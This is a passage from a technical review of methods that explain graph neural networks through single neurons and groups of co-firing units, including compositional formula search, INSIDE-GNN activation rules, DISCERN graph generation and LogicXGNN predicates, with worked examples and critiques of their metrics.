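On graphs, nodes take the place of pixels. Xuanyuan and colleagues wrote a separate list of base concepts for each dataset. The MUTAG list has 28 concepts, including "is X" and "is next to X" for each of the seven atom types, versions such as "is next to two oxygens", "has degree N" for N from 1 to 4, and "has a neighbour of degree N" for N from 1 to 3. The IMDB-Binary list contains only conditions on degree.

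With the MUTAG list, the search works as follows:

1. Score the 28 base concepts and their 28 negations, and keep the ten best.
2. Join each of these ten to each of the 56 by "and" and by "or", which gives 1,120 longer formulas. Score them and keep the ten best.
3. Repeat step 2 until the formulas reach the chosen length, and return the best one.

The method is a beam search of width ten. It scores about 2,300 formulas to reach a length of three concepts, whereas an exhaustive search would score about 700,000.

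The score multiplies the overlap by a second factor, the share of the neuron's activation that lies inside the concept:

score = overlap × (above-threshold activation inside the concept ÷ total activation)

Take a graph with six nodes and a threshold of 0.5:

| Node | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Above 0.5? | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
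| Concept true? | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |

Two nodes meet both conditions and three meet at least one, so the overlap is 2/3. The above-threshold activation inside the concept is 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7 out of a total of 2.0, a share of 0.85. The score is 2/3 × 0.85, or about 0.57. The method averages this score over all graphs in the dataset and looks for the formula with the highest average. (The signs in the published equations conflict. Taken literally, they would select the worst match.)

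Mu and Andreas set each neuron's threshold before the search. Xuanyuan and colleagues instead try several thresholds for every formula and keep the best result, which makes a difference even in this small graph:

| Nodes where the formula is true | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.15 | Threshold 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | **0.85** | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.57 | 0.43 | **0.68** |
| 1, 2, 6 | 0.57 | **0.95** | 0.71 |
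| 1, 2, 3, 6 | 0.43 | 0.71 | **1.00** |

Two formulas can thus be candidates for the same neuron while describing different hidden predicates. If activations are never negative, a formula can score 1 only if it is true at exactly the nodes with nonzero activation. A formula that is true at exactly the strongly active nodes scores below 1, because the weaker activations still count in the total.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested 18 such measures by randomly deleting half of a correct label's positive cases or randomly adding an equal number of false ones. A reliable measure should fall after either change. Overlap did, but coverage alone did not change when false cases were added, and precision alone often did not change when positive cases were deleted.

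The graph score is overlap multiplied by activation-weighted coverage. Suppose a formula matches a neuron perfectly and the neuron has the same value at all active nodes. Deleting half of the formula's cases halves both factors, so the score falls to 0.25. Adding as many false cases as there are true ones halves only the overlap, so the score falls to 0.5. The score therefore penalizes formulas that are too broad less than those that are too narrow.

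### Neurons in trained networks

The networks for MUTAG and IMDB-Binary had three GIN layers, and the one for Reddit-Binary had three GCN layers. All had 64 units per layer, sum pooling and a single linear layer at the end, so each neuron has one weight for each class.

In the MUTAG network, the carbon-ring neurons, such as neuron 0, typically contribute much more to the prediction than the nitro neurons, such as neuron 50. Neuron 22 fires on atoms that belong to neither a carbon ring nor a nitro group, and counts towards "not mutagenic". Neuron 28 fires on atoms that have exactly one carbon neighbour and are neither fluorine nor chlorine.

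Some of these descriptions go beyond what the search could have found. The MUTAG list has no concept for rings, so "carbon ring" is the researchers' interpretation of the formulas and of pictures of the activations. The list can describe the nitrogen of a nitro group as "is nitrogen and is next to two oxygens". Its closest description of the oxygens is "is oxygen, is next to a nitrogen and has a neighbour of degree 3", which also fits the oxygen of pyridine N-oxide, even though the nitrogen there is bonded to two carbons and only one oxygen.

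The results are cleanest on IMDB-Binary, where many neurons scored a perfect 1, meaning that a formula about node degrees was true at exactly the nodes where the neuron was active. This is also the easiest case, because the graphs have structure but no node features.

We can learn little about a neuron's role from its formula alone. Neuron 21 (degree at most 7) and neuron 12 (degree at most 5) both fire at nodes of degree 5 or less, but they have opposite effects. Only neuron 21 fires at nodes of degree 6 or 7, where it favours action, so the contrast between the two depends on a narrow range of degrees that neither formula specifies. The exact limits are also uncertain because the degree conditions in the list go up in steps of two, so a neuron with a true limit of 6 would get 5 or 7.

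In Reddit-Binary, neuron 51 responds to a few busy users connected to many others, a pattern typical of question-and-answer threads. Neuron 46 fires on users more than one step away from a busy user and counts against the discussion class. This is surprising because discussions might be expected to contain long chains of replies. Xuanyuan and colleagues suggest that these chains collapse because the same people comment repeatedly and each user is a single node.

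They also explained whole classes by listing the neurons with positive weights towards a class, together with their formulas, and compared these explanations with graphs generated by XGNN. For action films, XGNN produced only a single node, and its graphs for mutagenic molecules contained no carbon rings. The comparison only placed examples side by side, so it does not show whether people would understand the model better with the formulas.

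### Importance, training and depth

Xuanyuan and colleagues found that removing a neuron and seeing what changes is a poor test of whether it matters to a GNN's prediction, because so many neurons are redundant. When three neurons detect nitro groups, removing any one of them can leave the prediction unchanged.

They instead measured how differently a neuron contributes to the classes. For a neuron with pooled value n and weights w₁ and w₂ towards two classes, its importance for one graph is the variance of its two contributions:

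importance = ( n(w₁ − w₂) / 2 )²

A neuron with equal weights towards both classes gets a score of zero, however strongly it fires. Redundancy is still a problem, because three duplicate neurons would each get full credit.

Xuanyuan and colleagues trained ten models on different splits of each of two datasets, MUTAG and Reddit-Binary. They left out IMDB-Binary because nearly all its neurons scored highly. Most neurons scored closer to 0.5 than to 0 or 1, and so did the most important ones. The researchers take this as a sign that the most important neurons are harder to summarise. This is weak evidence, because when most neurons score near 0.5, the most important ones probably will too, even if importance and score are unrelated.

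They consider a score of 0.5 sufficient for a good explanation. Such a score could come from an overlap of 0.7 and a share of 0.7. If the formula picks out as many nodes as the neuron is active on, it misses about 18% of the active nodes, and about 18% of the nodes it picks out are inactive. That may be accurate enough for a rough label, but not for predicting the neuron's behaviour on a particular molecule.

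A second measure, "correctness", is the strength of the correlation between a neuron's pooled value and the model's error. It rose with the score on MUTAG and slightly on Reddit-Binary. This does not show that well-described neurons help accuracy, because the measure ignores the sign of the correlation. A neuron that fires mostly when the model is wrong can rate as high as one that fires when the model is right.

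Scores generally fell as training went on. Xuanyuan and colleagues trained models for between 1 and 400 epochs (passes through the training data). On MUTAG, models trained for 100 and 400 epochs had the same test accuracy but clearly different scores. On Reddit-Binary, accuracy improved over the first 50 epochs with little loss in score, but later the scores dropped sharply and accuracy hardly rose. Xuanyuan and colleagues suggest a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

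The early scores may also be high simply because the weights are still close to random after one epoch. Neurons with random weights may respond mostly to atom types and degrees, which the base concepts describe directly. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) ran a formula search on untrained image networks and got labels such as "black or blue or grey". A search always returns a formula, so scores from an untrained GNN would be a useful baseline.

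Depth had a similar effect. In networks with ten layers, the mean score fell from layer to layer, and the last layer usually scored lower than the last layer of shallower networks. Xuanyuan and colleagues suspect that this is linked to over-smoothing, in which repeated message passing makes the vectors of different nodes more alike. The base concepts could also be responsible. After ten layers, the receptive field extends ten edges from a node, but no concept in the MUTAG list describes anything more than two edges away. A neuron that uses more distant information would score badly even if it had a simple description.

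### From the best formula to a concept detector

The search shows that one formula scored higher than the others it tried. One has to assume much more to conclude that the neuron detects the concept that formula describes.

These descriptions assume that the search found the best formula. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) computed the optimal formula for image neurons and compared it with the one found by beam search. With overlapping concepts, beam search returned a different formula for 9% of neurons in one network, 23% in another and 39% in a third. The difference in overlap was small (for instance, 0.073 against 0.077), but most of the differing formulas contained different concepts, so a nearly optimal score does not guarantee a nearly correct description. On MUTAG, one could avoid this problem for short formulas by scoring all 700,000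 of them.

The search is also limited in the shape of the formulas it can build. Because it adds one concept at a time, the last concept can always determine the value of the whole formula. "… and X" is false whenever X is false, and "… or X" is true whenever X is true. In (A ∧ B) ∨ (C ∧ D), with four unrelated concepts, no single concept can determine the result, so adding these concepts one at a time can never produce an equivalent formula. A neuron that responds to "a nitrogen next to an oxygen, or a carbon next to a chlorine" would need a formula of this form.

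The most common objection is to the hand-picked base concepts. Mu and Andreas describe a neuron whose formula was "cradle or bus or fire escape", but which apparently detects vertical rails, a concept the annotations had no label for. Similarly, the exact rule for the nitro-like unit in MUTAG includes "at least four oxygen neighbours", which the list of base concepts for MUTAG could express only indirectly, as "degree 4, next to three oxygens and not next to any other type of atom".

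Recent work on vision models tries to remove this restriction. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) draws its candidate concepts from a knowledge graph. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) lets the user write any list of concepts. A segmentation model marks where each concept appears in the images, and the formula search proceeds as before. For a scene classifier, the mean overlap at the strongest activations was 0.079, compared with 0.070 with human annotations in place of the segmentation model's.

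The advantage was larger for a network that identifies bird species, for which no suitable annotations were available. Annotated images of other scenes gave some of its neurons labels such as "pool table" and "car". A hundred participants rated the relevance of explanations that used a list of species, colours and body parts at 4.30 out of 5, compared with 1.51 for explanations that used the annotated images.

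Users can also extend the list after seeing the results. One neuron in the scene classifier first got the label "trade name", and adding concepts such as "shop" gave a formula with higher overlap. But someone still has to think of the missing concept, and the segmentation model makes mistakes, such as labelling vertical tanks as arcade machines. Visual patterns remain difficult because segmentation models rarely cover them.

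Labelling is much easier on graphs. A short program can mark every atom in a six-carbon ring without errors and without a segmentation model. However, a larger vocabulary can make an explanation worse. "Belongs to a six-carbon ring" might well get the highest score for neuron 0, even though a three-layer GIN cannot test for a closed ring. Base concepts for a GNN should therefore be limited to properties its layers can express.

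Two formulas can also score equally well for a trained neuron, as the nitro label and the exact rule did for the constructed unit. In their study of optimal formulas, La Rosa and Gilpin found a neuron for which beam search returned "(ball pit or flower) and not dining room". No image showed a ball pit in a dining room, so the formula "(flower and not dining room) or ball pit" had exactly the same overlap, and the data could not show whether the exception applied to ball pits. Similarly, the MUTAG formula for neuron 28 excludes fluorine and chlorine but not bromine or iodine. The neuron may treat these atoms differently, or bromine and iodine may be too rare in the data for excluding them to improve the score.

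The choice of data can change a label completely. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, labelled 123 image neurons with each of two datasets, and 60 got very different labels. One was "pool table" with the first dataset and "horse" with the second. Xuanyuan and colleagues searched on the training graphs. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend testing a label on data not used to find it, which would be easy to add here.

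La Rosa and colleagues showed how much the threshold matters for trained neurons. They divided each image neuron's activations into five ranges and searched for a formula in each. One neuron matched windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. When they considered all the ranges, about 85% of neurons responded to unrelated concepts, compared with the 31% that Mu and Andreas found at the strongest activations.

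Thresholding also loses detail. This matters particularly in a GNN with sum pooling, where one node with a value of 2 contributes as much as ten nodes with a value of 0.2, but a yes-or-no formula treats all eleven nodes alike. Oikarinen and colleagues found that correlation, which uses the full activations, was better than overlap at picking the right label for neurons with a known function.

Finally, a score well below 1 leaves part of the neuron's behaviour unexplained. Some of it may be noise, but some may come from other concepts that share the neuron. Pertl, Xuanyuan and Liò (2025), in *Superposition in Graph Neural Networks*, examined this in small networks trained on graphs with cycles of three to six nodes. For each cycle length, they fitted a direction that indicates whether a node lies on a cycle of that length. The networks had 16 units in each layer, enough to give each cycle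 length its own direction. Yet in 44% of the GIN runs and 88% of the GCN runs with mean pooling, at least two of the directions nearly coincided, with a cosine similarity above 0.9 in absolute value.

Part of this is unavoidable, because the networks have to infer cycles from clues such as the spacing of the points where other paths attach. But the result means a neuron that responds to triangles may respond almost as much to squares, and a formula for only one shape would leave much of its activation unexplained.

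Pertl and colleagues also found that concepts line up better with individual neurons when pooling is closer to a maximum than to a mean. The networks in the 2023 study used sums, which, like means, do little to make a network keep each concept in one neuron. A concept may therefore be spread over several neurons, and a search that examines them one at a time would find only parts of it.

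## Rules over groups of units that fire together

When a concept is spread over several units, a set of units may describe it better than any one of them. For example, if one unit fires on nitrogen and sulfur atoms and another on nitrogen and chlorine atoms, only nitrogen atoms activate both. *On GNN explanability with activation rules* (Veyrin-Forrer, Kamal and colleagues, 2024) presents INSIDE-GNN, a method that searches for groups of units that tend to fire together in graphs of one predicted class. It then searches for a readable description of the nodes where they fire.

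### From activations to rules

The method runs a collection of graphs through a trained network and builds a binary activation matrix for each layer, with one row for every node of every graph and one column for every hidden unit. An entry is 1 if the unit's value at that node is above zero, and 0 otherwise.

An activation rule A → c consists of a set of units A and a class c. A node activates the rule if every unit in A is active there, regardless of the other units. The left side is therefore a hidden predicate, a conjunction of single-unit tests with threshold 0. The rule's support is the set of graphs that contain at least one node activating the rule and that the network assigns to class c.

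Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues illustrate this with four small graphs, which have 21 nodes in total, and a layer of six units. The network assigns graphs G1 and G2 to class 1, and G3 and G4 to class 0. The example rule is "units 1 and 6 → class 1". Three nodes activate it:

| Node | Active units |
|---|---|
| G1, node 1 | 1, 2, 6 |
| G1, node 3 | 1, 2, 6 |
| G2, node 2 | 1, 3, 5, 6 |

This rule's support is G1 and G2. If rules also required all other units to be inactive, it would have no support.

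### Scoring a rule by surprise

A layer of 20 units has about a million possible sets of units, and many of them pick out nearly the same nodes. INSIDE-GNN ranks them by subjective interestingness, which measures how much someone who already knows certain facts about the matrix would learn from a rule. At the start, these facts are how many nodes activate each unit and how many units are active at each node. The background model uses these facts to assign a probability p(v, k) that unit k is active at node v. Many probability assignments fit the facts, and the method uses the one with maximum entropy, which adds no further assumptions.

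An active unit with probability p carries −log₂ p bits of information: 0 bits if it was certain to be active, 1 bit if p is 1/2 and 2 bits if p is 1/4. The rule's information content (IC) adds up the bits for all its units and all its supporting graphs. If several nodes in a graph activate the rule, only the most surprising one counts. For the example rule, the two nodes in G1 have the same probabilities:

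| Graph | p for unit 1 | p for unit 6 | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | 0.72 | 0.34 | 0.47 + 1.56 = 2.03 |
| G2 | 0.99 | 0.47 | 0.01 + 1.09 = 1.10 |

The total is 3.13. Longer rules are harder to understand, so the method divides the total by a description length (DL) of 1 plus 0.6 per unit. For two units, the DL is 2.2, and 3.13 / 2.2 is about 1.42.

To favour rules that are specific to one class, the method calculates the same ratio for the other class and subtracts it:

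score(A → c) = w · IC(class c) / DL − w′ · IC(other class) / DL

The weights w and w′ give more influence to the smaller class. In the example both are 1, and no node in G3 or G4 activates the rule, so the score remains 1.42. Unit 6 alone would score 0 because it is equally surprising in both classes.

Once the method has chosen the best rule, it sets the probabilities of the rule's units to 1 at the nodes that activate it. Since −log₂ 1 is 0, the rule's information content drops to zero, and similar rules lose part of theirs. For example, the rule with units 1, 2 and 6 would have scored 1.01 before this update, but scores only 0.30 after it because unit 2 is the only one that still adds information. The search then starts again. In the experiments it returned up to ten rules per layer and class, all with scores above 10. (Scores grow with the number of supporting graphs.)

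The published probabilities in this example seem to belong to the wrong units. By the method's definition, a unit's probabilities should add up to the number of nodes where it is active. Unit 1 is active at 5 nodes, but its probabilities add up to 13.6, which is much closer to the 13 nodes where unit 5 is active. If each unit is given the probabilities that fit its number of active nodes, the rule scores about 1.75 and unit 1 alone scores about 1.63. The pair still scores higher, but unit 1, which is active only in class 1, accounts for most of the score.

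A more serious problem is that the background model treats units as independent, although a network can contain near-duplicates, such as the nitro detectors in the MUTAG network. If three units were exact copies, seeing all three active would be no more informative than seeing one, but the calculated information content would triple. The description length would rise only from 1.6 to 2.8, so the three-unit rule would score about 1.7 times as high as the one-unit rule. The search also adds any unit it can include without losing a supporting graph, which tends to put duplicates in the same rule. A rule with six units may therefore contain much less information than six independent units would.

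### Describing the nodes where a rule fires

A chemist cannot interpret a list of active units, so INSIDE-GNN has a second stage that describes the same nodes in readable terms. This stage uses subgroup discovery, a family of methods that search for conditions under which a property is unusually common. Here the property is that a node activates the rule.

Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues use two description languages. The first consists of numerical conditions on a node's degree, the number of triangles it belongs to, its clustering coefficient (the share of its pairs of neighbours that are linked) and its betweenness centrality (how many shortest paths pass through it). The conditions can also apply to sums and averages of these measures over the node's neighbours. The second consists of subgraphs that occur frequently within the receptive field of the activating nodes.

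Both use weighted relative accuracy (WRAcc) as the score. Let n be the number of examples, n⁺ the number that activate the rule, n_D the number that fit the description, and n_D⁺ the number that do both. Then

WRAcc = (n_D / n) × (n_D⁺ / n_D − n⁺ / n)

Weighted relative accuracy (WRAcc) is the share of examples that fit the description, multiplied by the difference between the description's precision and the precision of random guessing. For example, if 50 of 100 nodes activate a rule and a description fits 40 nodes, 36 of which activate the rule, WRAcc is 0.4 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.16. A perfect description would score 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25, which is the highest possible value. When only 10% of the examples activate the rule, the maximum falls to 0.09.

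The clearest result comes from BA-2motifs, where every graph contains either a "house" (a square with a triangle on top) or a five-node cycle. One rule with six units had a supporting node in 474 graphs that the network classified as houses and in 16 that it classified as cycles. The best description of the supporting nodes, with a WRAcc of 0.24, was "has degree 2, is in no triangle, and has a neighbour in one triangle", which describes the two bottom corners of the house.

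The description may be much less precise across the whole dataset than its score of 0.24 suggests. At most three of the 25 nodes in a house graph fit it, so the first factor could not exceed 0.12 if the calculation used all nodes. A score of 0.24 requires a selection in which about half the nodes activate the rule. On such a selection, a description that fits 98% of the activating nodes and 2% of the others would score 0.24. But if only 1,000 of the dataset's 25,000 nodes activate the rule, the same description would fit 980 of them and 480 others, a precision of 67%.

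The description also cannot be exactly what the units compute, because message passing cannot detect closed rings such as triangles. For example, we can remove one sloping roof edge from each of two copies of a house graph, then join the top of each roof to the corner that lost its edge in the other copy. The two triangles become a single six-node cycle, but every node keeps the same unravelling and therefore the same hidden vectors. The rule still fires at the bottom corners, although the graph contains no triangle. The description works on BA-2motifs because triangles occur there only in houses.

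Other descriptions are even further beyond what the network can compute. One requires a betweenness centrality of exactly 0.07608695652173914, which depends on the whole graph and which three layers of message passing cannot calculate.

Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues used subgraphs to describe the rules for Mutagenicity. Several match known toxicophores (structures that make molecules toxic) or parts of them: a nitrogen with two hydrogens, as in aromatic amines; a nitrogen with two oxygens, as in aromatic nitro compounds; and a chain of carbons from the "bay" or "K" regions of fused carbon rings. The paper shows the subgraphs with a WRAcc above 0.1.

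Several activation rules were described by the same subgraph. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues suggest that the network may contain redundant units, that the rules may fire at different atoms of the same fragment, or that subgraphs may be too crude to express the difference. If two rules fire at different nodes, a shared description can be exact for at most one of them. Comparing the nodes would help to distinguish these explanations, because redundant rules would fire at the same atoms, while two rules for a carbon–nitrogen bond might fire at its opposite ends.

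The method makes the second case hard to detect because it only requires a fragment to occur somewhere in the receptive field and does not fix the position of the central atom. It also takes negative examples only from graphs in which the rule never fires, so a description of a rule that fires on nitro nitrogens is never tested on the neighbouring oxygens.

### Building a graph for each rule

The same group also tried to show each rule as a single graph. *In pursuit of the hidden features of GNN's internal representations* (Veyrin-Forrer, Kamal and colleagues, 2022) introduced DISCERN, which builds on the rules of INSIDE-GNN, which had circulated as a working paper since 2021. DISCERN starts from a small graph and adds one edge at a time, using Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many random continuations and spends more time on the promising ones.

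Each candidate's score is half proximity to the rule and half realism. Realism depends on how often the candidate's atom types bond with each other in the dataset and how many neighbours they usually have. It is included because graphs optimised only for a network's output can be chemically meaningless. Of 40 graphs that XGNN generated for Mutagenicity, only one occurs in any of the dataset's molecules. DISCERN's graphs are more realistic, though one contained a hydrogen with two bonds.

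Proximity has three versions. Cosine similarity compares the node's whole hidden vector with the rule, so activity in other units lowers the similarity. Cross-entropy uses only the rule's own units. The third version subtracts the graph's best match with any rule in the collection.

For one Mutagenicity rule, cross-entropy produced part of an amine group (NH₂), the third version produced ammonia (NH₃), and cosine similarity produced a vinylidene group, which has carbon but no nitrogen. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues note that amines and vinylidene groups are known to be toxic. However, all three graphs contain an atom with at least two hydrogen neighbours, and the units may respond to that whether or not the atom is nitrogen. A single graph cannot express "any atom with two hydrogens" because each atom in it must be a specific element. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues acknowledge this limitation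 and suggest adding a wildcard label.

DISCERN's graphs came closer to the rules than those of other methods. For Mutagenicity, the average distance between the hidden vector and the rule was 3.47 with cosine similarity, compared with 3.90 for mined subgraphs and 4.63 for random graphs. But this distance uses 1 as the ideal value for each unit in the rule, while the rule only requires a value above zero, so a graph that activates the rule very strongly can seem far from it.

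In *Improving the quality of rule-based GNN explanations*, Kamal, Vincent and colleagues (2022) avoid impossible molecules by starting from a real one. They take the supporting graph most similar to the others on average, then delete nodes one by one as long as this improves the graph's cosine similarity to the rule. For one rule from the AIDS dataset, which classifies molecules by activity against HIV, this raised the similarity from 0.48 to 0.65 and left a ring of five atoms.

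### How much of the network the rules capture

Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues tested whether the rules together represent the network. They counted how many nodes in each graph activate each rule and trained a decision tree to predict the network's output from these counts. All the networks had three GCN layers with 20 units each.

| Dataset | Rules | Tree's agreement with the network | Time to find the rules |
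|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2motifs | 20 | 0.98 | 3 minutes |
| AIDS | 60 | 0.96 | 1.4 hours |
| BBBP | 60 | 0.89 | 1.7 hours |
| Mutagenicity | 60 | 0.87 | 12 hours |
| Proteins | 29 | 0.87 | 2.3 hours |
| DD (proteins) | 47 | 0.86 | 59 hours |

The trees retain much of what the networks use. The AIDS figure is partly due to class sizes, since always guessing the larger class would be right about 80% of the time. The trees also receive the rules as sets of hidden units, so their accuracy is not evidence about the quality of the readable descriptions. Geng and colleagues criticise rule-based explanations in general for measuring fidelity at such an intermediate stage.

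Activation rules can also explain single predictions by highlighting the nodes that activate a rule. For these explanations, Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues use "fidelity" in a different sense, to mean the drop in the predicted class's probability after removing the highlighted part. "Infidelity" is the drop after keeping only that part. A good explanation has high fidelity and low infidelity.

| Dataset | Fidelity: INSIDE-GNN | Fidelity: GNNExplainer | Infidelity: INSIDE-GNN | Infidelity: GNNExplainer |
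|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity | 0.582 | 0.177 | 0.237 | 0.140 |
| BBBP | 0.362 | 0.100 | 0.374 | 0.099 |
| AIDS | 0.175 | 0.036 | 0.767 | 0.036 |

GNNExplainer, a widely used local explainer, highlights about half of each graph, while INSIDE-GNN highlights between 10% and 27% here. The pattern on these datasets is the same when both methods are limited to ten edges. The parts INSIDE-GNN finds are therefore often necessary for the prediction but rarely sufficient. On AIDS, keeping only the highlighted part changed 81% of the predictions. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues attribute this to using one rule at a time and expect combining rules to work better.

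The reported gains in fidelity, which average 231% over the best competitor, should be discounted somewhat because INSIDE-GNN tries its various rules on each graph and keeps the one with the highest fidelity, the same measure used to compare it with other methods. On BA-2motifs, the nodes it highlights, together with their edges, make up more than 99% of the graph. Keeping them therefore preserves the prediction, while removing them changes the prediction for every house graph to "cycle" but never changes the prediction for a cycle graph to "house". The version limited to five edges is more informative. Removing those edges changed 92% of predictions, compared with 52% for PGExplainer.

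Because the exhaustive search can be slow, Kamal and colleagues compared it with faster searches. It took 69 hours on Mutagenicity, while beam search took under 20 minutes on each of four datasets. These times are only a rough guide, since their exhaustive search took over two hours on BA-2motifs, against 3 minutes in the original experiments on the same type of processor. On the three molecular datasets, the exhaustive search found the rules with the highest total score. On BA-2motifs, however, choosing the best rule at each step did not always produce the best set. For one layer and class, the exhaustive search's first two rules scored 700 and 261, while Monte Carlo tree search found rules scoring 674 and 433.

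### What "on" and "off" leave out

As with single neurons, thresholding discards how strongly units fire. The constructed nitro-like unit is 1 in the activation matrix at both nitro and nitrate nitrogens, so a rule built on it could not separate the two groups without another unit. Thresholding also discards the information needed to identify a concept that the network stores as a direction, if that concept depends on the relative activation strengths of several active units.

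In *ActiMine-GNN*, Raj and Mileo (2025) choose the thresholds on validation data instead. They then use a fast standard algorithm to find frequent sets of active units, and train decision trees with at most four questions per path. A typical rule requires at least one node with one set of active units and at least one node with another. On three datasets, keeping only the highlighted nodes preserved the network's prediction in 88% to 94% of the graphs to which the rules applied. They do not compare these results with INSIDE-GNN's, and their rules still consist of hidden units without a readable description.

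Ignoring inactive units also loses information. With the constructed units h and g, the rule "h is active and g is inactive" picks out the nitro nitrogen. INSIDE-GNN rules can only require units to be active, so the closest one is "h is active", which also includes the phosphates.

Kamal and colleagues also allowed rules to require that some units be inactive. On BA-2motifs, searching with these extra conditions gave a higher total score than the exhaustive search over active units alone. On AIDS, it beat the other approximate searches but not the exhaustive one, and on BBBP it did not help. Monte Carlo tree search with the extra conditions was too slow to produce results for Mutagenicity. They consider the experiments too preliminary to decide whether inactive units are worth including.

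## Predicates that combine neighbourhood shape with activation

An activation rule specifies which units are active at a node but nothing about the graph around it, so INSIDE-GNN needs a second search to describe where a rule fires. In LogicXGNN (Geng et al., ICLR 2026), each hidden predicate combines the shape of a node's neighbourhood with the on/off states of a few units at that node. The method then joins the predicates into a rule for each class, and a separate step translates them into conditions on node attributes.

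### Building the predicates

LogicXGNN needs only the graphs, the network's predictions and the final hidden vectors of the nodes. It works as follows:

1. For every node, take the receptive field and compute a hash, a short string that serves as a fingerprint of its shape. The hash ignores node attributes, so a nitrogen with three neighbours and a carbon with three neighbours get the same string in a one-layer network.
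2. Average the node vectors of each graph, as mean pooling does, and fit a decision tree that predicts the network's output from these averages. Keep the units and thresholds that the tree uses.
3. Compare each node's own values with those thresholds. Write 1 for a value that reaches its threshold and 0 for one that does not.
4. Pair each node's hash with its string of bits. Every distinct pair in the training graphs becomes a predicate, and a node satisfies it only if both parts match.
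5. For each training graph that the network classified correctly, mark which predicates are true of at least one node.
6. Fit a second decision tree that predicts the class from these marks. Its paths are the class rules.

Geng and colleagues argue that this design follows message passing, because nodes whose receptive fields have the same shape go through the same pattern of computation. They take the thresholds from a tree fitted to the network's own predictions, and find that a few units are often enough to match the network's accuracy. They record the shape separately because over-smoothing can hide structural differences in the node vectors.

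The method is also faster than GraphTrail, which fits formulas over subgraphs by symbolic regression. *Extracting Interpretable Logic Rules from Graph Neural Networks* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports average times of 48 to 128 seconds on five datasets, while GraphTrail took between 18 minutes and seven hours.

### An example with five graphs

Geng and colleagues illustrate the steps with five small graphs. Each node has two attributes, its degree and a type (A or B). The network has one layer and two hidden units, and it classifies all five graphs correctly. The first tree selects one unit, with a threshold of 0.18:

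| Graph | Shape | Values of the unit | Mean | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | a centre with three neighbours | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.125 | 0 |
| G2 | a centre with four neighbours | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.12 | 0 |
| G3 | two joined centres, each with two more neighbours | 0.1 five times, 0.2 | 0.117 | 0 |
| G4 | a triangle with one extra node | 0.1, 0.1, 0.48, 0.5 | 0.295 | 1 |
| G5 | a triangle with two extra nodes at one corner | 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.46, 0.5 | 0.272 | 1 |

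Applying the threshold to single nodes produces six predicates. With one layer, the neighbourhood consists of a node and its direct neighbours:

| Predicate | Neighbourhood | Bit | Present in |
|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | one neighbour | 0 | all five graphs |
| p2 | one neighbour | 1 | G1, G3, G5 |
| p3 | two neighbours | 1 | G4, G5 |
| p4 | three neighbours | 0 | G1, G3, G4 |
| p5 | four neighbours | 1 | G2 |
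| p6 | four neighbours | 0 | G5 |

Only p3 is present in both class 1 graphs and absent from all class 0 graphs. The second tree therefore needs only one question, and its rules are "p3 implies class 1" and "not p3 implies class 0".

### Simplifying the published rules

The rules for real datasets are longer. On Mutagenicity, with at most three questions per path, a molecule belongs to class 1 (not mutagenic) if it satisfies any of five clauses:

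- ¬p1 ∧ ¬p2 ∧ ¬p20
- p1 ∧ ¬p2 ∧ ¬p20
- ¬p2 ∧ p20 ∧ p66
- p2 ∧ ¬p38 ∧ p64
- p2 ∧ p38 ∧ ¬p17

The first two clauses differ only in p1. Since p1 must be either true or false, they collapse to ¬p2 ∧ ¬p20. The third clause then no longer needs p20, because the new first clause already covers the molecules without it:

(¬p2 ∧ ¬p20) ∨ (¬p2 ∧ p66) ∨ (p2 ∧ ¬p38 ∧ p64) ∨ (p2 ∧ p38 ∧ ¬p17)

So p1 has no effect on any prediction, and a chemist would be mistaken to take it as a reason for one. The tree probably splits on p1 because this separates the training molecules slightly. For example, 95% of one group and 70% of the other might be non-mutagenic, which makes the split useful for fitting the tree even though both branches lead to the same class. The same simplification removes p54 and p59 from the BBBP rules and p113 from the BA-MultiShapes rules.

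The IMDB-Binary rules contain a different problem. Two of the printed clauses for class 1 can never be true, since one requires both ¬p268 and p268 and the other both ¬p267 and p267. These are probably misprints, because a decision tree would not ask the same question twice. Without the extra negations, the ten-question tree simplifies to

¬p0 ∧ (p274 ∨ p267 ∨ p268 ∨ (¬p16 ∧ (p270 ∨ p276 ∨ p333 ∨ p278 ∨ p282)))

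### Recovering the BA-MultiShapes rule

BA-MultiShapes allows a stricter test because its true rule, "exactly two of house, wheel and grid", is known. Geng and colleagues report that LogicXGNN recovers part of this rule when the second tree has depth 5 and all of it at depth 10. They print only the depth-5 rules, which have ten clauses for class 0 and eight for class 1. A tree of depth 10 can have up to 1,024 paths, more than the 800 training graphs, so the depth-10 rules may be much longer than the true rule, which has three clauses.

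They also report that earlier rule-based methods fail on this dataset. Azzolin and colleagues, who developed one of those methods, had found that their formulas matched the true rules on synthetic data. The results may differ partly because Geng and colleagues reran the method without the filters in its published code. They say those filters favoured graphs with clear and frequent patterns.

A neighbourhood hash could detect a house that is joined to the random graph by a single edge. Whichever corner that edge touches, at least one other corner is two steps away. In a three-layer network, the receptive field of that far corner contains the whole house and one outside node. This receptive field has the same shape in every graph where the house is attached at the same kind of corner, so a few predicates can cover nearly all houses.

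But this explanation relies entirely on the hash, which comes from the data, so recovering the true rule is weak evidence that the network follows it. The network's test accuracy was only about 80%, and step 5 leaves out the training graphs it got wrong. Those graphs could show where the network's behaviour departs from the true rule.

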